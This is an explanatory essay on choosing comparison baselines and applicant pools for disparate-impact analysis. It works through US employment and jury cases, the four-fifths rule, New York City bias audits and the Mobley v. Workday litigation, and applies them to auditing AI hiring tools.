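Justice White, by contrast, suggested that the government should have looked first at the people who applied to Hazelwood. His opinion appears in the official reports after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a case about height and weight rules for prison guards. He argued that the area's teachers were useful only as a stand-in for those applicants, so the government might at least have had to explain why the two groups would be similar. Hazelwood School District (1977) had argued in its brief that it hired Black applicants at a higher rate than applicants generally. The district and the government disagreed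 about whether the records could show how many applicants were Black.

It is unclear how the trial court would have settled these issues. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's file on the case ends with the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling and contains no outcome for the proceedings that were supposed to follow.

### When the general population will do

Nobody in *Hazelwood* suggested comparing the district's teachers with all residents of St. Louis, but the U.S. Supreme Court had accepted a comparison with all residents earlier that year, in *Teamsters v. United States*. The employer in *Teamsters* was a national trucking company. Of its 1,828 line drivers, who drove long distances between cities, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames.

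The government compared the drivers at individual terminals with the people living nearby. In Atlanta, all 57 line drivers were white, while Black residents made up 22.35% of the metropolitan area and 51.31% of the city itself. A random draw would have produced about 13 Black drivers from the metropolitan area or about 29 from the city. The shortfall is about four standard deviations for the metropolitan area and nearly eight for the city. Here too the government could have used either area, but both led to the same conclusion.

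The company objected that the government had not defined the areas precisely. It also said the government had not shown that minority residents lived near the terminals, could get to them, or were fit and qualified to drive trucks. The Court replied that these objections affected only the accuracy of the comparison, and that no refinement of the figures could hide an almost complete absence of minority line drivers.

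The government's second comparison avoided most of the objections because it included only people who already drove for the company. They could all reach a terminal, were healthy enough to work, and could drive a truck. Of the 2,919 white drivers, 62% were line drivers and the rest drove locally. Of the 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers, 7% were line drivers.

The general population was an acceptable baseline for truckers because driving a truck is a common skill and easy to learn. In a footnote to *Hazelwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court added that when a job requires special qualifications, a comparison with the general population may have little value. The evaluator should then use the smaller group who have those qualifications.

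The rule therefore depends on how easily someone could acquire the skill. The baseline for truckers includes people who have never driven a truck, but the baseline for teachers excludes people who might have become teachers but never trained. The Court did not say how much training a job must require before the baseline is limited to people who already have it. A job that takes a week to learn should clearly be treated like trucking, and one that requires a degree should be treated like teaching. For a job that requires a six-month course, an evaluator could reasonably use either baseline and should report the results for both.

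### Total or eligible population

*Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the source of the Court's rule of two or three standard deviations, also involved a dispute over who was qualified, in this case to serve on a grand jury. Rodrigo Partida challenged the grand jury that had indicted him in Hidalgo County, Texas. Commissioners appointed by a judge drew up the lists of potential grand jurors at their own discretion. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's residents but only 39% of the people on the lists over 11 years (339 of 870).

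Chief Justice Burger objected in dissent that many residents could not legally serve as grand jurors, who had to be adult citizens able to read and write English. He argued that the challenger should have to produce figures for eligible people. In *Alexander v. Louisiana*, an earlier jury case that Burger cited, the U.S. Supreme Court had started with the adult population, which it presumed eligible.

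The opinions in *Castaneda* contain enough census figures to try several baselines:

| Population | Mexican-American share | Expected number among 870 | Shortfall of the actual 339, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 79.1% | 688 | 29 |
| Residents, leaving out everyone born abroad | 76.1% | 662 | 26 |
| Adults | 72% | 626 | 22 |
| People aged 25 or over with some schooling | 65% | 566 | 16 |

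Burger was right that the first baseline is too broad. Narrowing it removes 14 percentage points from the expected share, but even the narrowest version leaves an enormous shortfall. The majority put the probability of getting so large a gap by chance, with the 65% figure, at less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. (The 65% figure is only an approximation of literacy. The census table left out people under 25, who could serve and may have had more schooling.)

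The majority preferred not to rely on the 65% figure, because no trial court had tested the assumptions behind it. It also had a better reason not to narrow the comparison, which was that Texas judges at the time did not check whether people could read and write until they were on the list and had come to court. Nothing in the record showed that the commissioners had checked literacy when they drew up the lists. If they had not, people who could not read should have appeared on the lists along with everyone else.

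The same reasoning applies to an automated process with several stages. Suppose a model shortlists applicants from their work histories, and a clerk later removes anyone without a license. If the model has no information about licenses, the comparison for its decisions should include unlicensed applicants, because excluding them would mean judging the model by a requirement it did not apply. The comparison for the final hires should include only licensed people.

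Burger also complained about the dates. The 1960 census had not counted Spanish-surnamed residents separately, so the majority had to assume that the 1970 share held for all 11 years, in a county that was changing fast. But a shorter period gave a similar result. During the two and a half years when the judge in Partida's case was in charge, 100 of the 220 people called were Mexican-American, while random selection would have produced about 174.

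Justice Powell accepted that the disparity was not due to chance, but he doubted that anyone had intended it. Three of the five commissioners who chose the grand jury list in Partida's case were Mexican-American. The majority would not presume that people never discriminate against their own group, and Texas had not called the commissioners to explain their choices. The justices disagreed about the cause of the disparity, and a better baseline would not have resolved that.

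### Two job categories inside one firm

An employer's other workers can be a poor baseline, even though their records are readily available and using them avoids having to define a geographic labor market. The U.S. Supreme Court majority explained why in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. The jobs on the cannery lines were unskilled, and most of the workers in them were Filipino or Alaska Native. Most of the other jobs were skilled and better paid, and went mainly to white workers whom the companies recruited in Washington and Oregon. Nonwhite cannery workers sued, and a court of appeals accepted the difference between the two workforces as enough to show a disparate impact.

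The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. As in *Hazelwood*, the comparison failed for the skilled jobs because the people on the cannery line did not represent the people qualified for the work. The majority also rejected the comparison for unskilled jobs off the line, calling the cannery workforce "both too broad and too narrow" as a baseline. That workforce included many people who had not sought the other jobs and never would have, and it left out many qualified people who had never worked in a cannery.

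The majority's most useful argument for an evaluator concerns the cannery jobs, many of which the companies filled through a union whose members were mostly nonwhite. Suppose a company has 100 line workers, 70 of them nonwhite, and 100 other workers, 15 of them nonwhite. The gap between the nonwhite shares is 55 percentage points. If the company stopped hiring through the union and the nonwhite share of the line fell to 15%, the gap would vanish, even though the company had not changed how it filled the other jobs, which were the ones the lawsuit was about.

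The ruling is easier to reconcile with *Teamsters* for the skilled jobs than for the unskilled ones. A comparison among the company's own drivers helped the government win *Teamsters*, but the local drivers were already doing work close to the work in dispute. The government also used that comparison to support its population figures, and it had individual testimony of discrimination. The plaintiffs in *Wards Cove* had nothing comparable for the skilled jobs. For the unskilled jobs, however, the majority conceded that cannery workers arguably had interchangeable skills. It answered that the employer's hiring rates for qualified applicants would show whether the selection process had a disparate impact, provided that the employer was not deterring people from applying.

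Two years later, the U.S. Congress reversed other parts of *Wards Cove* in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*. The ruling had made it easier for employers to justify a practice that caused a disparity. An employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff then had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. The Act moved the burden of proving the justification back to the employer. One stated purpose of the Act, which OpenCasebook reprints, was to restore the concept of "business necessity" as it stood before *Wards Cove*.

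Congress did not revive the comparison between two job categories, and it kept the idea that a plaintiff should identify what caused the gap. The new provision, as quoted in vLex's *Antidiscrimination Legislation*, still refers to "a particular employment practice". The ruling on baselines therefore remains useful, but the 1989 rules on business justification are out of date.

An evaluator repeats the cannery mistake by comparing the people a recruiting model recommends for engineering jobs with those it recommends for warehouse jobs. The result would change if the warehouse candidates came from somewhere else, even if the model treated engineering candidates exactly as before.

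### How far workers will travel

City and county borders define a labor market only roughly, since workers cross them every day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered a more precise method in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Olson's Dairy Queens, Inc.* (1993). Olson's ran nine fast-food restaurants in and around Houston. Of the people it hired between 1978 and 1987 whose race was known, 8.1% were Black.

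The EEOC's expert, Mahlon Straszheim, began with everyone in the Houston metropolitan area who worked in food preparation and service. Of these workers, 25.2% were Black. He then adjusted for the time it would take to reach each group of restaurants and for how long Black food workers typically traveled, according to the census:

| Restaurants | Black share of the labor market, adjusted for travel | Black share of hires |
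|---|---|---|
| Spring Branch (six) | 19.8% | 6.5% |
| Bellaire (two) | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Katy (one) | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Straszheim calculated that race-neutral hiring would produce the pattern observed at Spring Branch less than once in 100,000 times, and the one at Bellaire less than 3 times in 1,000. The Katy restaurant showed no significant gap, although comparing it with the 25.2% metropolitan figure would have suggested a large shortfall.

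To see how such an adjustment can work, suppose 1,000 food workers live near a restaurant, 10% of them Black, and another 1,000 live across town, 40% of them Black. Together they are 25% Black. If the workers across town are half as likely to take a job at the restaurant, each of them should count for half as much. The weighted pool then has 100 + 200 = 300 Black workers out of 1,000 + 500 = 1,500, or 20%. The weighting lowers the Black share only because a larger share of the workers across town are Black, and it would raise the Black share if the neighborhoods were reversed.

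Olson's expert, Ira Chorush, defined a much smaller market. He found that of the 60 people who worked at the Spring Branch restaurants in April 1990, more than half lived within a mile of their restaurant, over 80% lived within three miles, and many were high school students. He concluded that most people willing to work at Olson's were young, wanted part-time jobs and lived very close by. The trial court found this persuasive and ruled for the company.

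The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision because the reasoning was circular. If an employer turns away Black applicants from other neighborhoods, its staff will be mostly white people who live nearby. Comparing the staff with a labor market chosen to match it will then show no discrimination, even if there was a lot.

This doesn't undermine Stevens's argument in *Hazelwood*, although he also used the addresses of people the employer had hired. Those addresses can show that an area belongs in the market. If a third of new teachers come from the city, then people there can plainly reach the job and are willing to take it. But if no new teachers come from the city, that doesn't show the city is outside the market, because the reason may be distance or the employer's own choices.

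The applications that Olson's had received were better evidence of where its potential workers lived, and hundreds came from people who did not live near a restaurant. The applications also suggested that Straszheim's travel adjustment, if anything, favored the company too much. Black people made up 29.6% of the applicants whose race was known, above even the unadjusted baseline of 25.2%. At Katy, where the travel-adjusted baseline showed no problem, they were 27.6% of applicants and 11.1% of hires over the same years. Straszheim put the probability of that difference under race-neutral hiring at less than 2 in 1,000.

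Olson's could have argued that it preferred people who lived nearby, perhaps because they would be more punctual. The court thought this might conceivably be a legitimate reason, but the company had never shown that it used distance as a hiring criterion.

### Testing a labor-market baseline for an AI system

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to screen applicants for nursing posts, and a reviewer wants to know whether the hospital's recruitment as a whole disadvantages Black nurses. The reviewer has found a census figure for nurses in the metropolitan area. The cases suggest that this figure could be wrong because it includes people who are not qualified, covers the wrong area, or reflects another employer's policy.

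To decide who is qualified, the reviewer should list what a person must have on the day they start work, leaving out anything the hospital would teach them. A nursing license belongs on the list, but familiarity with the hospital's record-keeping software does not. The reviewer should also leave out any requirement that is in dispute. If the complaint is that the model rejects people with less than five years' experience, a baseline of nurses with at least five years' experience would hide the effect. If the hospital checks a requirement only after the model has made its choices, the reviewer should include it in the baseline for the final hires but not in the baseline for the model's choices.

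Estimating how far the labor market extends requires evidence about where people could come from, and the addresses of the hospital's current staff supply only part of it. They can justify including a neighborhood, but a neighborhood should not be excluded just because no staff live there. Census data on commuting is a better starting point, and applicants' addresses can then be used to check whether the estimate is realistic. A hospital with several sites may need a figure for each, as Olson's did, because a single average could hide a gap at one site or suggest a false one at another. For remote work, such as a nurses' advice line, the market may be limited by the states in which a license is valid rather than by commuting time.

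Another organization's policy may also distort the baseline, as Hazelwood said had happened to the St. Louis figure. A nearby hospital might have run a large program to recruit Black nurses, or might have a history of turning them away. The reviewer should find out whether the policy was in force when the census was taken, how much it changed that hospital's staff, and where those nurses would otherwise have worked. The answers may justify adjusting the figure up or down. They rarely justify excluding the other hospital altogether, since its nurses may still be willing to move.

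Screening models create a newer version of this problem. If other hospitals in the area already use the same model, their staffs partly reflect its choices, and a comparison with them could show no gap even if the model had kept Black nurses out of every hospital. Buying different models may not prevent this, because Bone and colleagues found that post-trained models agree closely about whom to exclude. The reviewer could instead use records of licensed nurses, because they include people no hospital has hired.

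## Choosing the applicant pool: the people the system actually judged

A census figure for a labor market includes many people whom a screening tool never evaluated. Applicant-flow data leaves them out because it records only who applied and who advanced, by group. Applicants are usually the closest match for a claim about a decision rule, because the tool could have accepted or rejected every one of them, and nobody has to estimate how far people would commute or whether they wanted the job. In *Hazelwood*, Justice White likewise treated the area's teachers as only a stand-in for the people who applied.

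But the records begin when someone applies, so they leave out people the employer discouraged or failed to reach. They can also be misleading about the people who did apply.

### What each comparison tests

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 300 of them women, and a model advances 100 people, 30 of them women. The selection rate is 30 / 300 for women and 70 / 700 for men, or 10% for both. The impact ratio is 1, so the applicant data shows no disparity.

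Now suppose women are 45% of the relevant labor market. On that baseline, we would expect 45 women among the 100 people who advanced. One standard deviation is √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5, so the actual count of 30 is about three standard deviations below the expected 45.

Both results are correct. The first comparison tests only the screener. The second also tests recruitment, including where the employer advertised, what the ad said and who decided to apply. The shortage of women arose during recruitment, and the model left it unchanged. In a labor market that is 45% women, 450 of the 1,000 applicants would be expected to be women, but only 300 were.

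A reviewer who had only the labor-market figure might ask the developer to fix the model. But advancing 45 women from this pool would mean accepting 15% of the women and 7.9% of the men, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.52. With only the applicant data, though, the reviewer would miss the recruitment problem.

If 450 women had applied and the model had still advanced 30 women and 70 men, the selection rates would be 6.7% for women and 12.7% for men. The group that advanced would have the same mix of women and men as before, but the gap would have arisen in the screening.

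### Who counts as an applicant

The number of applicants is the denominator of every selection rate, and it depends on who counts as an applicant. A rule that the US Labor Department issued in 2005 for federal contractors counted someone as an "internet applicant" only if they had expressed interest online, the contractor had considered them for a particular position, their application showed the basic qualifications, and they had not withdrawn.

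The third condition needs care when the model itself judges whether people have the basic qualifications, because an evaluator who first removes the "unqualified" may be removing the people the model wrongly rejected. As under the earlier rule for labor markets, the evaluator should leave out any requirement that is in dispute or that the model did not apply.

Keeping every unqualified applicant can also mislead. If 500 men apply with no relevant training and few untrained women do, men's selection rate will fall even if the tool treats trained men and women the same. An evaluator can report the rates both for everyone the tool judged and for those who meet a minimum qualification that nobody disputes.

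Outreach can distort the rates in a similar way. Suppose an employer usually gets 400 male and 100 female applicants and advances 20% of each. It then runs a campaign that attracts another 100 women, 5 of whom advance. The number of women who advance rises from 20 to 25, but women's selection rate falls to 12.5% and their impact ratio to 0.63. An employer who looked only at the ratio might cancel a campaign that had helped more women advance.

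Repeat applications can also distort the comparison. Suppose each application has a 10% chance of advancing, whoever sends it. Someone who sends ten applications has a 65% chance of advancing at least once, while someone who sends two has a 19% chance. If older people send more applications, counting the *people* who advanced will make the tool look biased in their favor. To test the tool, the evaluator should count applications within each job, without treating several from the same person as independent evidence.

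### People who did not apply

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted national figures in place of applicant data because the employer's requirement could have kept people from applying. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate in correctional psychology, did not weigh enough. Women were 36.89% of the state's labor force but held 12.9% of the guard jobs (56 of 435).

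The height rule alone would exclude 33.29% of American women aged 18 to 79 and 1.28% of men. The weight rule alone would exclude 22.29% of women and 2.35% of men. Together, the two rules would exclude 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men.

Alabama argued that the comparison should have used actual applicants. The majority disagreed, because people can easily check their own height and weight, and those who fall short may see no point in applying. Suppose 1,000 women are interested in the job and all 411 who would fail the rules don't apply. The other 589 apply and pass, so the applicant data shows a 100% pass rate for women, even though the rules excluded about 41% of those interested.

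The Court had made the same point in *Teamsters*, reasoning that if an employer put a "Whites Only" sign on its hiring office door, its victims would include the people deterred from applying as well as the few who ignored the sign.

Justice White, dissenting in *Dothard*, doubted that women made up the same share of people interested in guarding Alabama's prisons as of the general population. He was also not convinced that many of the interested women would fail the rules. He wrote that a plaintiff could show that a requirement had distorted the applicant pool, but that nobody had tried to do so in this case.

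His first doubt matters less than it seems to, because the main figures compare failure rates. That comparison holds even if women apply less often than men, as long as the women who are interested are about as tall and heavy as other women. His second doubt challenges that assumption, but the assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even if interested women failed at only half the national rate, about 21% of them would be excluded, against less than 1% of men.

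Whether this problem affects an AI system depends on what applicants know. A job ad that says "no career gaps longer than a year" can deter people in the same way as Alabama's rules. A model that quietly marks down career gaps can't deter people who don't know about it, so they will apply and the selection rates will show the effect. (This may change if a tool gets a bad reputation and people stop applying wherever they see it.)

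An evaluator can look for deterrence by comparing applicants with the labor market, as in the first example, or by checking who started an application but didn't finish it. The best evidence would come from an employer that removed a requirement, because the evaluator could see whether the mix of applicants changed. None of these checks is conclusive, since people also stay away because of pay, hours or location.

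### A balanced result after a skewed stage

Screening usually has several stages, and a later stage can hide what happened at an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), four Black state employees had worked provisionally as supervisors for almost two years but failed the written test required to keep the posts. The state then chose among those who had passed, considering past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and applied an affirmative-action program.

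The opinion gives the counts needed to work out the rates at each stage:

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

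Connecticut based its defense on the last row, which it called the "bottom line". The Court rejected that defense by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that someone who failed a discriminatory test gains nothing when the employer promotes another member of the same group. If the test was unrelated to the job, it had denied the four employees that opportunity.

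Justice Powell reasonably objected in his dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a court should judge it by what happened to the group. He expected the ruling to push employers to drop tests or hire by quota. He also pointed out that an employer could make the test score one factor in a single decision, leaving no separate stage to compare. The employer could then promote fewer Black candidates than Connecticut had without showing a disparate impact.

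Many AI tools, such as those that show a recruiter a score next to each résumé, never formally reject anyone. An evaluator can still treat the score as an output and compare how many people in each group received a high one, whatever the recruiter did afterward.

Powell's comparison is right for a claim about the whole pipeline, and the final promotions did not put Black candidates as a group at a disadvantage. But only the first row can support a claim about the test. An evaluation of a model should therefore divide the number of people who passed the model's stage by the number who entered it. If recruiters later correct a skewed shortlist by hand, the final hires will look balanced, but qualified people whom the model rejected will still have lost their chance.

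### The four-fifths rule

Under the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher ratio generally does not. In *Teal*, the ratio for the written test was 0.68.

The baseline here is whichever group did best, so the rule needs no outside population. Its weakness is that the ratio does not reflect how many people were counted. The agencies gave an example in questions and answers published in 1979. An employer picks 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, so the rates are 15% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.67. If the employer had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the rates would be 10% for men and 20% for women, and the rule would point to a disadvantage for men.

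This also happens in larger samples. If a fair process gives each of 50 men and 50 women a 20% chance of advancing, one sex's rate of advancing will be less than 0.8 times the other's more than half the time.

In large samples, the rule can miss a real gap. If a tool advances 50% of 5,000 men and 45% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.90 and the tool passes, even though 250 fewer women advance and the gap is about five standard deviations. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts acceptances or rejections. A filter that accepts 98% of men and 90% of women has an acceptance ratio of 0.92, but it rejects women at five times the rate of men.

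The guidelines allow for most of these problems. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting made the pool unusual. People who quote only the 0.8 threshold leave out these exceptions. An evaluator should report the counts, the gap in percentage points and a significance test alongside the ratio.

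The federal government is moving away from the rule and the theory behind it. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The EEOC's proposed withdrawal of the guidelines was still under White House review in October 2026, according to Law360.

Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. Evaluators could also still do the same arithmetic if the guidelines were withdrawn, but they would have to write their own caveats to replace the official ones. The 0.8 threshold was always a convention for deciding which cases deserved a closer look, so meeting it was never a good reason to declare a model fair.

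### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 builds the impact ratio into a duty to publish. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates has needed an independent bias audit every year and has had to post a summary. The city's rules set out the calculation:

1. Sort the people whom the tool assessed by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, are a category of their own.
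2. If the tool selects people, find each category's selection rate. If it gives scores, find the share of each category that scored above the median of the whole sample, which the rules call the scoring rate.
3. Divide each rate by the highest category's rate.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require comparisons by age or disability. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must explain why and give the category's size and rate.

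The scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median, may not reflect who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if recruiters interview only the top 100, and those are 80 men and 20 women, the interview rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.25. An evaluator should use the same cutoff as the employer. If recruiters have no fixed cutoff, testing several plausible ones is better than using the median alone.

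#### Pooled data

The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, which may come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it also gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Combining data makes an audit possible for small employers, but simply adding the employers' numbers together can reverse the result.

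Here is an invented example with two employers:

| | Women advanced | Men advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 280 of 800 (35%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 14 of 200 (7%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 294 of 1,000 (29.4%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 1.63 |

Women do worse at both employers, but the pooled figures favor them because most women applied to the employer that accepts a larger share of its applicants. Pooling can also create a gap when each employer treats men and women alike. If Employer A advanced half of its applicants and Employer B a tenth, and most men applied to A and most women to B, women would have a much lower pooled rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

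The remedy is to compare women and men within each employer before adding up the results. Employer A advanced 380 of its 1,000 applicants, so at equal rates for women and men it would have advanced 304 of its 800 women. Employer B advanced 94 of 1,000, so the expected number is 18.8 of its 200 women. The expected total is about 323 women, but the actual total was 294. This comparison reveals the shortfall of 29 and still uses every applicant's data. The same method works for jobs within one employer, where women and men may apply for posts with very different acceptance rates.

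A single total can also hide gaps in other ways. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Stanford University researchers found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit at the aggregate level and still systematically screen some people out.

#### Test data

If there is too little historical data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that did not come from actual use of the tool. The summary must then include the reason for using test data and an explanation of how the auditor obtained it.

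Using test data changes what an audit measures. If the auditor writes matched résumés that differ only in the name, the result is a paired test, which provides evidence about equal treatment. If the auditor invents a varied set of candidates, the ratio depends on how realistic each group's spread of qualifications is. Neither method measures selection rates among real applicants. Two published ratios of 0.9 may therefore measure different things, so a reader has to check the description of the data before comparing them.

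#### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". Mills lists misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the posted audits among the main faults. The city's consumer department had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

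So a published impact ratio may have had little outside scrutiny. A reviewer who relies on one should ask which employers supplied the data, which jobs it covered, and how many people had no recorded sex or race, a number the rules require the summary to include. A large number weakens the result, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

### Mobley v. Workday

The hardest version of the question is before a federal court in San Francisco, where job seekers are suing Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed the case in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and been rejected every time. He and the other plaintiffs claim that the software's AI features disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.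 Workday denies this.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. No court has yet decided whether the tools have a disparate impact. The rulings so far concern who may sue, under which laws and with what data.

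#### The people the software scored

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed for the time being as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can opt in to one lawsuit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whose applications the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The result must have been something other than a recommendation and must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

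The definition leaves out people whose employer had switched the AI off and anyone sorted only by criteria the employer had chosen. In the second case, according to the order, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet an employer used to sort people by age. In July 2025, Lin declined to exclude people who had applied through HiredScore, a screening product that Workday acquired after the suit began, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported.

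Workday objected that the group would include people unqualified for the jobs. Lin answered that a disparate-impact claim does not require each person to have been qualified, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. She accepted that including unqualified people might make the disparity harder to prove later. For an evaluator, too, everyone the tool scored belongs in the first comparison, though differences in qualifications may explain part of any disparity.

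The order also leaves open what counts as a recommendation. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If only "strong" counts, there may be a gap for older applicants that disappears when "good" counts too, just as the median can give a different result from the top 100.

A selection rate can't be calculated from a group made up only of people who were denied recommendations, because none of them was selected. The comparison has to cover everyone the same feature scored, including the people it favored and the people under 40.

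#### The missing records

The plaintiffs have struggled to get that data. According to a May 19, 2025 discovery order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), they asked for "applicant flow data". They also asked for the group membership of the people in the data Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday said that no such membership data existed, and the court accepted this.

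A year later, the court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant records. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). The court also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes the ruling on customer data to the customer contracts, which cover who owns the data, keep each customer's records separate and allow disclosure only in narrow circumstances.

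Workday did have to hand over the reports it files with the government about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools. But those reports cover current employees, many of whom may have joined before the tools existed, so they are a poor substitute for records of who applied and who advanced.

Age is especially difficult to determine because few employers ask applicants for it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation year or length of experience could serve as a proxy. Either would misclassify some people, such as those who earned a degree at 45. An evaluator would have to check whether these errors could produce or hide a gap between age groups.

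#### The case since June 2026

In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software penalizes signs of illness such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff with the tools (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.).

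The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both court filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the records the plaintiffs obtained don't give applicants' ages, so their expert did no analysis by age. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

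One of Workday's arguments uses employers that had not enabled a disputed feature as the baseline. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at nearly 500 of these employers and at 112 that had enabled it. This is weak evidence that the feature made no difference, because most applications fail with or without AI. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say there were more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 8 offers per 100 applications, so most people will report mostly rejections from any employer. It would be more useful to compare the gap between older and younger applicants at employers with the feature on to the same gap at employers with it off.

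Even that could mislead, because employers that enable AI screening may, for instance, be larger or receive more applications per job than those that don't. Following the same employers before and after they switched the feature on would be better.

### The pool for a vendor with many customers

Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software and that each one enables and configures the features itself. It concludes that a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. In her 2025 order, Lin took a different view for the early stage of the case. She wrote that in nearly every large disparate-impact case, a common policy affects some regions or divisions more than others, and may not affect some at all, but that this does not prevent proof of its overall effect.

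The two positions are easier to reconcile in statistics than they may be in court. Three pools suggest themselves for a vendor's tool:

- **Everyone who applied through the platform.** This pool is too broad, because it includes people at employers that never enabled the feature. They would dilute any effect the tool had.
- **The applicants of one employer.** This pool suits that employer, which has to answer for its own results. For the vendor it is often too small, and a modest gap repeated at hundreds of employers might not be significant at any of them.
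- **Everyone whom the same feature scored, compared within each job.** This pool fits a claim about the vendor's tool. The evaluator works out the expected number for each job and adds up the differences, as in the example with two employers, so that jobs with different acceptance rates are never mixed.

The third pool assumes that the feature is roughly the same tool everywhere. Workday disputes this, and says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. If so, each feature should be analyzed separately, as should each major version or setting. The plaintiffs also allege that one tool learned from each company's existing employees. If so, it could favor different groups at different companies, and its average effect across all of them could be near zero. An evaluator should therefore publish the spread of results across employers next to the total.

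Recruiters' decisions complicate the vendor's case further. Data that records only who got an interview reflects both the tool's scores and how recruiters used them. A vendor that wants to take responsibility for its product needs the scores to assess the tool separately from the recruiters, and the interview records to see whether the scores affected who was interviewed. It therefore has to agree with its customers in advance on what they will record and share.

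No applicant pool can serve as the baseline for Fetch, one of the disputed features. Fetch searches for people who might suit an opening, including people who previously applied for other jobs, and suggests them to recruiters. Those people have not applied for the new job, so a selection rate among its applicants would leave out the people Fetch was choosing from.

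## When nobody applied: job ads, candidate search and ranking

A job ad on a social network has the same problem as Fetch, because the platform chooses who sees it before anyone has applied. Suppose a platform shows a vacancy to 8,000 men and 2,000 women, and 1% of each group applies. The employer gets 80 male and 20 female applicants, and can't tell from their selection rates how the pool became 80% male. Most of the missing women never knew the job existed, unlike the people Alabama's height rule deterred.

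Ad platforms can skew delivery even when the advertiser wants a balanced audience. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes how platforms favor people they predict will respond, and those predictions can follow stereotypes. In an earlier audit, Facebook delivered bodybuilding ads to an audience that was over 80% male. Price can also skew delivery. In a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, ads for careers in science and engineering reached more men than women because competition from other advertisers had made women's attention more expensive. A platform that spends a fixed budget efficiently will then buy more views from men.

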